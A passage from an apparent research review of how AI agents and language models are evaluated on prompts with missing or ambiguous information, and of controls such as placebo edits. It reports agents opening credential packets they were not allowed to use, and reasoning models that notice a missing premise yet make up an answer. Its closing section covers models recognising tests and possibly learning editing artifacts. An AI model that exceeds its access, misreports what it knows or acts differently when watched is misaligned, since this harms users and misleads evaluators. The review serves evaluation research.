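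Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points, a drop that an evaluator who checked only whether the agent finished would miss. Unclear context increased token use the most, to about 60% more than with the complete prompt.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that received only a file name and asked what to do with it counts as not having finished. To allow for this, Huang, Li and colleagues estimate what would have happened if someone had answered:

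estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

If the agent doesn't ask a question, the run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent asks a question, the run's score is the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. For example, if the agent solves the complete version two times out of three, the run scores 0.67.

This method avoids the simulated user's quirks, but it scores agents generously. It assumes the user supplies everything that was missing, so a question about a minor detail scores as high as one about the important missing information. It also doesn't penalize the agent for any rule it broke before asking.

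Estimated success is higher with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, even though agents succeeded only half as often, because they asked questions more than twice as often. This supports Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice a complete deletion more readily than a vague phrase. However, the difference in asking was much smaller for context, and agents asked no more often when constraints were missing than when they were ambiguous.

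Scores on complete prompts were a poor predictor of scores on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models scored highest of the five models on complete prompts but had the lowest average scores on incomplete ones. The harness, the software that runs the model, also had a large effect on how often agents asked for missing information. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A published asking rate therefore applies to a model and its harness together, and the same model may behave differently in another product.

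### Rules the agent was never told

The zero in the last row of the table raises a question of fairness. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over £200, but the assistant hasn't been told. Should it lose marks for refunding £300 without approval?

One reason to say yes is that the shop loses £300 either way. People do forget to state their rules, and an evaluator has to count the breaches to find out what happens when they do. Some rules also shouldn't need stating. The restrictions in AM-Bench's published examples cover things like credentials, session tokens and private account data. A competent contractor hired to schedule a meeting wouldn't open a file of passwords even if nobody had forbidden it, and an agent that would is a risk to anyone who forgets to forbid it.

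On the other hand, no assistant could work out the £200 limit. Deducting marks for exceeding it would favour assistants that ask permission for everything, which are tiresome to use. It also wouldn't measure judgement, since a careful assistant and a reckless one would both have made the refund.

AM-Bench's prompts strengthen the second argument, because at least some of them do more than leave out a rule. In the meeting-scheduling task, the complete prompt forbids the agent to use tools that expose validation packets, and the tool's description warns that the packet contains protected credentials and isn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, the description becomes "Get the complete validation packet for this task," and the prompt tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is doing what the prompt suggests,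 so the task no longer tests only how an agent handles missing information.

That probably explains much of the zero. Huang, Li and colleagues examined only one combination closely, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. The agent exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs with the complete prompt and 95.0% with the constraints missing. It is hard to attribute such a large jump to poor judgement when the prompt no longer contained the warnings and encouraged the agent to look.

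Whether to deduct marks depends on what the score is for. It should include every breach if it estimates the damage when users forget their rules, but only breaches of rules the agent could have inferred if it measures the agent's judgement. To check whether a rule could be inferred, an evaluator could show an experienced person the same prompt and tool descriptions and ask whether they would have opened the packet without checking first. The ambiguous version is a fairer test of judgement, because the prompt still forbids clearly secret material. Agents followed the rules in only 46.6% of those runs, but the tool descriptions there also presented the packet as part of the job.

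### Noticing a gap without asking

A model that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed and carried on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, give evaluators a way to tell. Fan and colleagues looked at how such models handled their school maths problems with a missing premise. They counted a response as declining if it identified the missing information and either refused to give an answer or asked for what it needed. Lengths are in tokens and include the reasoning:

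| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, premise missing | Declined when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (no separate reasoning) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, and most of them declined to answer less often than the non-reasoning models did. o1 was an exception, so long reasoning doesn't rule out a good response. Much of the extra text was repetition: the model reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant, doubted the guess and started again. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

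Fan and colleagues then had GPT-4o check each reasoning step for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses to problems with a missing premise, on average at about the second step. Yet it declined to answer only 16.5% of these problems. On formulas with undefined variables, it expressed doubt every time and declined 6% of the time. The published rates cover only unsolvable problems, and a model that habitually doubts itself might express similar doubts about solvable ones. Even so, the gap between 95.5% and 16.5% is too wide to result mainly from the model failing to notice that a premise was missing.

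Models ask for missing information more often when the prompt says they can. For *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either the question or one premise from harder maths problems to make 1,311 incomplete ones. One example is to find how many 60-centimetre tiles are needed for a living room 6 metres long, with no width given. Given only the problem, five reasoning models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time. When the prompt said they could ask, the rate rose to about 50%, while the rate on complete problems stayed below 9%.

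The invitation also changed how long the models reasoned. With it, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on competition problems with a missing premise was 0.61 times as long as on complete problems when it asked about the missing premise, and 2.11 times as long when it didn't. Without the invitation, its reasoning was more than twice as long in both cases. This fits the idea that the model often detects the gap early but treats a maths problem as something it has to answer. The reasoning may also have been shorter when it asked because those gaps were easier to spot.

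Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification.

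Saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous overstates the first result. Most of them were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions, so they tended to call questions ambiguous in general. A model that always did so would recognise 100% of the ambiguous questions, just as a model that always asks for clarification would have no false negatives in Ambig-SWE. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The prompts also matter, because asking a model whether a question is ambiguous raises a possibility it might not have considered, while asking it to answer directly discourages it from asking questions.

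The findings on mathematics come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Su and Cardie's paper is from May 2026, but its models are of the same age or older, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and all of these models have newer successors. The 2026 models in AM-Bench still asked the user a question in only 4.9% to 31.8% of runs, depending on what was unclear. AM-Bench doesn't count doubts expressed in the reasoning, so it can't show how often these newer models noticed the gap and carried on without asking.

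## Separating missing information from a damaged prompt

Cutting a prompt changes its form as well as its information. If an evaluator deletes "4417" from "Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932", the assistant receives "Please refund order to my Visa ending in 0932". The message now lacks the order number, but it is also shorter and ungrammatical. If the assistant replies with a question, the cause may be the missing number or the broken sentence. The difference in score between the prompts in a matched pair therefore combines these effects.

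### The placebo edit

Patients may feel better just from taking a pill, so medical researchers give some of them a placebo, a pill with no drug in it. The equivalent here is a placebo edit, p(q), which is the same kind and size of edit as the cut but removes nothing the task needs. For example, deleting "my" from the customer's message gives "Please refund order 4417 to Visa ending in 0932". Like the cut, this edit removes one word from the middle and leaves slightly broken English, but the message still includes the order number.

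Let S(q), S(p) and S(u) be the average scores on the complete, placebo-edited and cut prompts. The score could be the success rate or the rate of asking questions. Suppose the damage to the prompt's form changes the score by D, and the missing information changes it by I. If the two effects add, then

S(p) = S(q) + D

S(u) = S(q) + D + I

and subtracting S(p) from S(u) leaves only the effect of the missing information:

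I = S(u) − S(p)

An ordinary removal test calculates S(u) − S(q), which equals D + I.

Here is an invented example. A model asks a question on 60% of cut prompts, 35% of placebo-edited prompts and 5% of untouched ones.

raw difference = 60 − 5 = 55 points

effect of damage = 35 − 5 = 30 points

effect of missing information = 60 − 35 = 25 points

More than half of the raw difference comes from damage to the prompt, so an evaluator who skipped the placebo would overstate the effect of missing information by more than a factor of two. With 200 separate prompts of each kind, the corrected figure would still have a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 34 points.

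If the placebo accidentally removes something useful, the correction will overstate the damage and understate the effect of the missing information. If the placebo harms the sentence less than the real cut does, the correction will do the reverse. Dropping "my" may do too little damage, because "refund order to my Visa" is harder to read than "refund order 4417 to Visa". Evaluators could ask people to rate how natural the edited sentences sound, without telling them which are placebos, and keep only pairs with similar ratings.

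Reading the model's questions also helps evaluators tell the two problems apart. "Do you mean your own Visa?" responds to clumsy wording, while "Which order?" responds to the missing information. But a confusing sentence could also lead a model to double-check an order number it already has, so evaluators still need the placebo.

### When the effects do not add

The subtraction assumes that missing information has the same effect on a damaged prompt as on a clean one. This fails when damage alone makes the model ask for clarification on most prompts. At 90%, missing information could add at most ten percentage points, however good the model was at noticing gaps. The assumption also fails if the damage draws attention to the gap, as in "refund order to my Visa", which is visibly broken where the order number should be.

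The effects also don't add if damage and missing information each prompt a question independently, because some prompts would have drawn a question for either reason. In the invented example, the model asks nothing on 65% of placebo-edited prompts and 40% of cut ones. The missing information therefore fails to prompt a question 0.40 / 0.65 = 61.5% of the time. On clean prompts, where the model asks nothing 95% of the time, removing the information would raise the rate of asking to

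1 − 0.95 × 0.615 ≈ 42%

which is an effect of about 37 points instead of 25.

Evaluators can find out which assumption is closer by testing a fourth version that lacks the information but reads naturally:

| Version | Message | Rate of asking (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, clean | "Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932" | 5% |
| Complete, damaged | "Please refund order 4417 to Visa ending in 0932" | 35% |
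| Incomplete, damaged | "Please refund order to my Visa ending in 0932" | 60% |
| Incomplete, clean | "Please refund my order to my Visa ending in 0932" | 30% if the effects add, 42% if they act independently |

An evaluator who could write a clean incomplete version of every prompt would have little need for the placebo. Writing these versions takes time, so it makes sense to write them for a sample of prompts and use the results to check the correction.

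### Presenting all the pieces at once

Laban and colleagues ran a large control of this kind when they split about 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Each model received every instruction in its original form, in pieces delivered over several turns by a simulated user, and, as the control, with all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list.

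The list has the same choppy wording as the pieces, but the model gets all of them at once. The drop from the original to the list therefore measures the harm from rewording, including any information lost in the splitting, and the drop from the list to the conversation measures the harm from delivering the information in stages.

The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction in each form. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list and about 61% with the staged conversation. So rewording accounted for roughly 5 points of the 39-point loss, and staged delivery for the other 34.

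The averages hide large differences:

| Model and task | Original | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, code | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4.1, databases | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, table captions | 27.0 | 36.7 | 20.0 |

Llama 3.3 scored 20.4 points lower on code in the conversation than with the original prompt, but rewording accounts for 19.3 of those points. Without the reworded list as a control, it would look as though the model handled conversations poorly. DeepSeek-R1 wrote better captions from the reworded list than from the original, so comparing only the original with the conversation would make staged delivery look less than half as harmful as it was.

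The 95.1% figure partly reflects how Laban and colleagues prepared their data. They ran trial simulations and discarded any instruction whose score fell by more than 20% when they presented its pieces all at once. This was meant to catch lost information, but it also removed the instructions whose scores fell most from rewording. They then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand and edited the pieces to sound natural. An evaluator who cuts prompts automatically, without these checks, should expect more than a 5% loss from rewording.

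The scoring has the opposite bias. In a staged conversation, a model can attempt an answer at every turn and gets credit for its best one, while the single-message forms allow only one attempt. Staged delivery therefore probably hurts performance more than the figures suggest.

### Late information and missing information

By the end of a staged conversation, the model has received everything, so the 34-point loss comes from getting the information late, not simply from missing it. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess at missing details in early turns, propose a full solution and then rely on it too heavily when the real details arrive.

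One of their extra experiments supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces at once and 59.1 when it received them in stages. The score rose to 76.6 when the simulated user ended the conversation with one message that restated every piece and said the earlier answers were wrong. That message contained the same information as the list, so the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier turns, which were still in the conversation.

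They also tried a translation task, which serves roughly as a control for staged delivery because the model could translate each part without seeing the rest. The user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time and asked for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 in stages, and GPT-4o mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Translation differs from the other tasks in many ways, and the automatic score is crude, but the result makes it less likely that long conversations are harmful in themselves.

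To measure the effect of missing information alone, an evaluator could test the model on the full bulleted list and, separately, on the same list without one bullet. Both prompts would have the same style, and the evaluator would never supply the missing detail.

### Repeating the test on other models

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, repeated the test on five small open models and kept the all-at-once control. These are their results for database queries, with the loss divided between its two causes:

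| Model | Original | All at once | In stages | Lost to rewording | Lost to staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 2.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 39.7 | 0.9 | 40.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.0 | 49.9 | 31.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.9 | 85.0 | 38.5 | 4.9 | 46.5 |

Rewording explains almost three quarters of the loss for Llama 3.2 3B and almost none of it for Qwen2.5 7B. The task matters too. On school maths, Llama 3.2 3B lost only 2.3 points to rewording. Evaluators therefore need to measure and correct for the damage separately for each model and each kind of task.

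Chen and colleagues then trained the models to wait for the missing details before answering. When the trained models received maths problems in pieces, they scored 92% to 100% of what the untrained models had scored with all the pieces at once. The pieces evidently contained enough information to solve the problems, and the untrained models had used it badly.

For a more recent commercial model, there is Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They reused Laban and colleagues' pieces for four tasks but left out the all-at-once control. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, averaged about 91 on the original instructions and 48.5 in stages. (The published average for the originals is 92.7, but the four task scores average 91.05.)

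Without the control, we can't say how much of that roughly 43-point loss came from rewording. Liu and colleagues also had a language model turn each conversation into one clear request before GPT-5.2 answered, which raised the average to 72.6. The request could draw only on what the user had already said, so missing information can't explain most of the drop. But the rewriting removed both the choppy wording and the delivery in stages, so it doesn't show which of them lowered the average.

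Laban's team has also retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The improvement may be smaller than that, because The Decoder describes the 33% as the drop from the all-at-once prompt to the staged conversation, whereas the 39% is relative to the original instructions. The older loss would be about 36% if it were also measured against the all-at-once prompt.

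### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers ran into the same problem years earlier when they tried to explain the decisions of image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. To find out which parts of a picture mattered, they covered some pixels and measured the drop in accuracy. But the altered pictures were unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy could drop even if the covered pixels were unimportant.

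Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect could be. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform average colour. New copies trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 63 points of the 76-point drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance, and about 13 from lost information.

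This method, remove-and-retrain, became a common way to test explanations, but a retrained model may rely on different pixels from the original. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the method's scores.

Covering part of a picture can also suggest a particular wrong answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and found that an older kind of image classifier drifted towards labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", an effect they call missingness bias. The bias largely disappeared when they used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, and left patches out instead of blacking them out. Training the older kind of classifier on pictures with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias.

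Input reduction, a method Feng, Wallace and colleagues described in 2018, revealed the opposite problem in language tasks. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to a model's prediction, as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only a word or two remained, which made no sense to people, yet the model's confidence stayed high. A steady score after a cut therefore doesn't prove that the prompt still contains enough information.

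The basic warning also applies to large language models, because an edit can affect the answer through its appearance. The word [REDACTED] may make a message look like a legal document, much as black squares make a photograph look like a crossword. The effect is probably smaller in language models, because they learn from huge amounts of text full of typos, blanks and unfinished sentences. A clumsy cut is far less strange to them than a mostly blank picture was to a classifier in 2018. Deußer and colleagues' anonymised benchmarks fit this view, since replacing names with labels usually did little harm.

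The remedies for image classifiers are harder to apply to text prompts. When Jain and colleagues left out a patch, the vision transformer still had the original position of every other patch. Deleting a word from a sentence shifts the words after it, so "order" ends up next to "to". Retraining is even less suitable, because few evaluators could retrain a commercial model for every removal operator, and training on cut prompts would teach the model how to respond to gaps, which is the behaviour they want to test. Placebo edits avoid these problems because they leave the model unchanged.

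### Other controls

Evaluators can also put the deleted detail back elsewhere in the prompt, as in "Please refund order to my Visa ending in 0932. The number is 4417." This version has the same broken sentence as the cut prompt but contains all the original information, so it may be the closest control available. If the assistant handles it as well as the original, the broken sentence did no harm. The drawback is that the extra sentence makes the message longer and draws attention to the number.

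In most published tests that restore details, the agent gets them only if it asks. For example, Pu and colleagues found that on the MCP-Atlas tasks with two details removed, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.7% without asking and 80.6% when it could ask. It had solved 100% of the complete versions, so the remaining gap of about 19 points could come from questions it failed to ask or from damage to the prompt.

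Some of that 19-point drop may be due to chance rather than to missing information or a damaged prompt. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that Opus and two other models had each solved at least once in three tries, so Opus's 100% on the complete prompts follows from the selection. Opus could fail three new tries by bad luck even with the prompt unchanged. Running the complete prompts again would show how much of the drop is due to luck in the original runs.

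The simplest placebo removes irrelevant details, which evaluators should choose before seeing the results. Pu and colleagues' benign variants resemble placebos, but they can't show whether damaging a prompt lowers success, because a variant counts as benign only if the agent succeeds on it.

People can also repair the grammar after a cut, which reduces the damage instead of measuring it. The repair should add nothing that hints at the missing detail. The complete prompt should be edited in the same way, or the incomplete one may end up better written.

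Evaluators can remove the same information in several ways. They could delete the order number, replace "order 4417" with "that order", and have someone write a new message without the number. If the model does equally badly on all three versions, the missing number is the most likely cause. If the results differ, either the wording matters or one version still contains part of the information. Pu and colleagues compared three strategies, but their released benchmark uses only deletion, so its scores include the effect of any damage deletion does to the prompt.

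| Control | Published tests that use it, at least in part |
|---|---|
| All the information in the altered wording | Laban and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Restoring the detail in a new place | Laban and colleagues, by restating every piece at the end; Pu and colleagues and Vijayvargiya and colleagues, if the agent asks |
| Removing details the task doesn't need | Pu and colleagues, through benign variants identified afterwards |
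| Editing by people | Treviño and colleagues, who cut queries by hand; Laban and colleagues, who edited the pieces |
| Several operators | Pu and colleagues, in a side experiment on TheAgentCompany |

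## Whether models can recognise a prompt that has been cut

An assistant that replies "Which order?" to "Please refund order to my Visa ending in 0932" may have learned that sentences broken in this way usually call for a question. If so, it is reacting to an artifact, a trace left by the editing, rather than to the missing information.

The worry that models can recognise cut prompts covers four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

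| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Cut prompts differ detectably from ordinary ones | A simple program that sees only the wording sorts new examples better than chance |
| The model represents the difference | A program that reads the model's internal activity sorts them better than one that reads only the wording |
| The model uses the difference to decide whether to ask or abstain | Its behaviour changes when researchers add or remove the trace, or alter the internal signal, and leave the available information alone |
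| The model concludes that someone is testing it | Signs of that conclusion are more common on cut prompts than on complete prompts that look equally odd |

An obvious difference in the text can have no effect on the model. Broken grammar can also affect a model without making it treat the prompt as a test.

### The precedent from reading comprehension

The clearest precedent is SQuAD 2.0, a test in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and either copies out the answer to a question or abstains. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the test. Crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, following instructions to stay on topic and to make sure the paragraph contained something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question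 is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the name, but a system that doesn't check whether the answer is there will pick the Act.

The researchers compared these questions with two automatically generated sets. The first set keeps each question but swaps its paragraph for another from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF, a way of counting shared words that gives rare words more weight. The second keeps the paragraph and uses rules to edit the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites.

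They scored the systems with F1, which for an answerable question measures how many words the system's answer shares with the recorded one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that appear in the recorded answer, and R is the share of the recorded answer's words that the system gave. If the recorded answer is "Colorado River" and the system says "lower Colorado River", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. For an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. These are the best average scores, out of 100, from three systems:

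| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Question edited by rule | 89.6 |
| Question paired with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Question written by a crowd worker | 67.6 |

The score with human-written questions was 15.4 points lower than with the harder automatic set and 22 points lower than with the easier one. These averages cover about as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. If the systems did equally well on the answerable questions across the sets, the 15.4-point gap would be about 31 points on the unanswerable questions alone.

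The swapped paragraphs were often barely relevant to the question, which made the missing answer easier to notice, so artifacts may not explain all of that gap. The rule-based edits are better evidence that editing leaves a trace, because they used a few kinds of substitution that a system could learn to spot. The systems had also trained on thousands of questions made by the same method as the test questions, so they could learn its patterns. A chatbot without that training might miss the same traces.

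Unanswerable questions written by people also contain traces that models can learn. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) gave answerable questions to three models trained on SQuAD 2.0. They then added a sentence to each paragraph that repeated the question's wording with "not" in front of an adjective. The answer was still there, but F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and the models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned to find the sentence most like the question and judge from that sentence alone.

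Fluent edits are possible, but some automatic methods produce text that any reader would notice. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, had three people rate questions from several sources:

| Source | Share unanswerable | Readability (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| CRQDA, a neural rewriting model | 91% | 1.40 |
| UNANSQ, another neural model | 56% | 2.46 |
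| Swapping names or opposites | 78% | 2.69 |
| Crowd workers | 83% | 2.91 |

CRQDA's questions were the most reliably unanswerable, but their English was the worst, as in "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?" A model may decline to answer such a question because it is garbled, not because information is missing. UNANSQ wrote readable questions, but 44% of them had answers, so a model could lose marks for answering correctly.

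### From one kind of unanswerable question to another

A model that has learned to recognise the traces left by one method of making questions should do worse on questions made another way. Tran and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that are consistent with this. Sulem, Hay and Roth found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on material from outside it. Asai and Choi found that models that had outperformed people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions still had difficulty with naturally unanswerable questions in two other collections, Natural Questions and TyDi QA. However, natural questions also differ in subject and in the length of the text models have to read.

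In *AbstentionBench*, the broadest comparison for chatbots, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made three of the datasets themselves by taking problems from GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the mathematics part of MMLU (exam questions), and deleting everything before the final question. Because the cuts fall between sentences, the remaining text is still grammatical, but some words no longer refer to anything. One GPQA problem became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", with four answers to choose from and nothing to show who "they" are.

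Other parts of the benchmark contain questions that read like ordinary searches, such as "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" It is tempting to compare the two. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained:

| Questions | Made by cutting? | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | 91% |
| MMLU mathematics | Yes | 70% |
| GPQA | Yes | 53% |
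| Unclear what the user intended | Mostly not | 82% |
| No known answer | No | 79% |

Scores on the cut sets fall both above and below those on the other sets, and differ among themselves by up to 38 points. Subject and format could explain much of this spread. GSM8K questions require a free-form answer, while the other two cut sets list options, which makes guessing easier. On MediQ, where Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the patient's details but kept the options, models almost never abstained.

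The per-dataset results therefore can't show whether models treat edited questions differently from natural ones. That comparison would need natural questions on the same subjects, in the same format and with the same amount of information missing. The results do suggest that cutting a prompt doesn't reliably make models more cautious, at least for the 2024 and early 2025 models in the benchmark.

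### What a model's internal activity contains

Researchers look for internal signs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Hidden states are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

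A probe's high AUROC may only mean that the two groups of questions use different words, so the probe needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the words. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline, a classifier based on TF-IDF word counts, for six open models and six datasets. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and their AUROC averaged 0.94 to 0.98 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset.

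Two of the datasets contain questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", and on these a classifier using only word counts scored 0.94. The answerable questions came from trivia collections and are worded differently, so a good probe score on these datasets is little evidence that a model recognises unanswerable questions.

The result was very different on SUM, a set of mathematics problems in which each unanswerable problem is a lightly edited copy of an answerable one. Some of the edits delete a key fact, which makes SUM the closest of the six to a removal test. Word counts scored 0.24, worse than guessing, probably because the training data often included the other version of a test problem, with the opposite label. Across the mathematics and reading datasets, the probes beat word counts by 0.44 to 0.72, so the models evidently represent something that word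 counts don't capture.

A probe that outperforms word counts could still be detecting traces of editing, because word counts ignore grammar and word order, which a clumsy deletion can damage. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities a request calls for, uses stronger baselines, including short word sequences and sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning). Some of its test requests have deliberately misleading wording. On those requests, its probe of Llama 3.1 8B was right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the baselines. The probe had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so surface cues had probably helped it as well.

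Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on another. Between two mathematics sets, the probes transferred with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. They may still have detected a trace of editing common to both sets, because researchers made the unanswerable problems in each by altering solvable ones. The probes also transferred between two reading sets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. A shared trace is less likely here because crowd workers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, whereas the unanswerable MuSiQue versions keep the original question and replace a paragraph it depends on.

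The same researchers tested conversations in which the user supplies a task piece by piece, as in Laban and colleagues' experiments. Probes trained on single questions mostly failed there, and in 74% to 98% of conversations they indicated too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, only slightly above the 0.91 reached using word counts from the user's messages.

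### Whether the model acts on it

A model can represent that information is missing and still answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave SUM's problems to five open reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Yet for most of the models, probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. By then a model may already have written that a fact is missing, so the probes could partly be detecting that statement, a weakness that Kamiński and colleagues' probes don't have.

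*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) distinguishes more directly between a model's internal representation of missing information and its behaviour. Before extra training, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, explicitly identified a missing premise in its reasoning on nearly four in five unanswerable problems, but it still made up an answer 42.7% of the time. Further training made it abstain more appropriately. Probes fitted to the original model worked almost equally well on the trained one, with an average AUROC of 0.955 against 0.957. The training seems to have changed how the model responded to gaps, with little effect on its ability to detect them.

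To show that an internal signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the signal. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four reading datasets. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of question and subtracted:

v = average(h for unanswerable questions) − average(h for answerable questions)

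Here h is the hidden state at one point in the model, and v is a direction that leads from "answerable" towards "unanswerable". They then pushed the hidden states along v while the models processed new questions:

| Change to the hidden state | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push along v | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strong push against v | 19.4% | 2.0% |

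The direction clearly influences abstention, but the researchers chose it from many candidates because it most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". Pushing the models strongly along it also made them decline questions they could have answered, so it may work partly by making models decline whether or not they can answer. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that changing a small number of neurons similarly made models more or less likely to abstain on ambiguous questions.

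Neither experiment isolates an artifact. If researchers computed v from cut and complete prompts, it would reflect both the missing information and the broken wording, so pushing along it would change how the model responds to both.

There is also good evidence that models ignore obvious cues. Word count alone could have separated most of Ambig-SWE's short summaries from the full issues, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that most of the models they tested failed to tell them apart, despite stark differences in language and detail. Huang and colleagues made a very obvious cut by removing the question itself from some mathematics problems. In the examples they publish, DeepSeek-R1 invented a question in the first paragraph of its reasoning and went on to solve it.

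Those models are from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since had reasons to train on this kind of prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with content removed. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) on solvable problems altered to make them unsolvable. Such training could teach a model to check whether it has enough information, or to recognise the way its developers edit prompts, and the model could do well on an ordinary removal test either way.

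Exam boards have had a similar problem with students. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) recounts that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, once included questions about whether the information given was enough to solve a problem. These questions were dropped because they were too easy to coach for.

### Whether the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. That finding concerns tests in general, and no published study appears to have measured whether cutting a prompt makes a model more likely to suspect a test.

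In one example, Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1, a reasoning model from 2025, a question about how fast a ladder slides down a wall, without the ladder's length or any speed. Its reasoning suggested that the problem came "from an exam or something", that the original might have had a figure, and that the user might have forgotten the length. It then chose one of the four answers. The model had inferred that a fuller version existed, but none of these explanations was that the details had been removed to test it.

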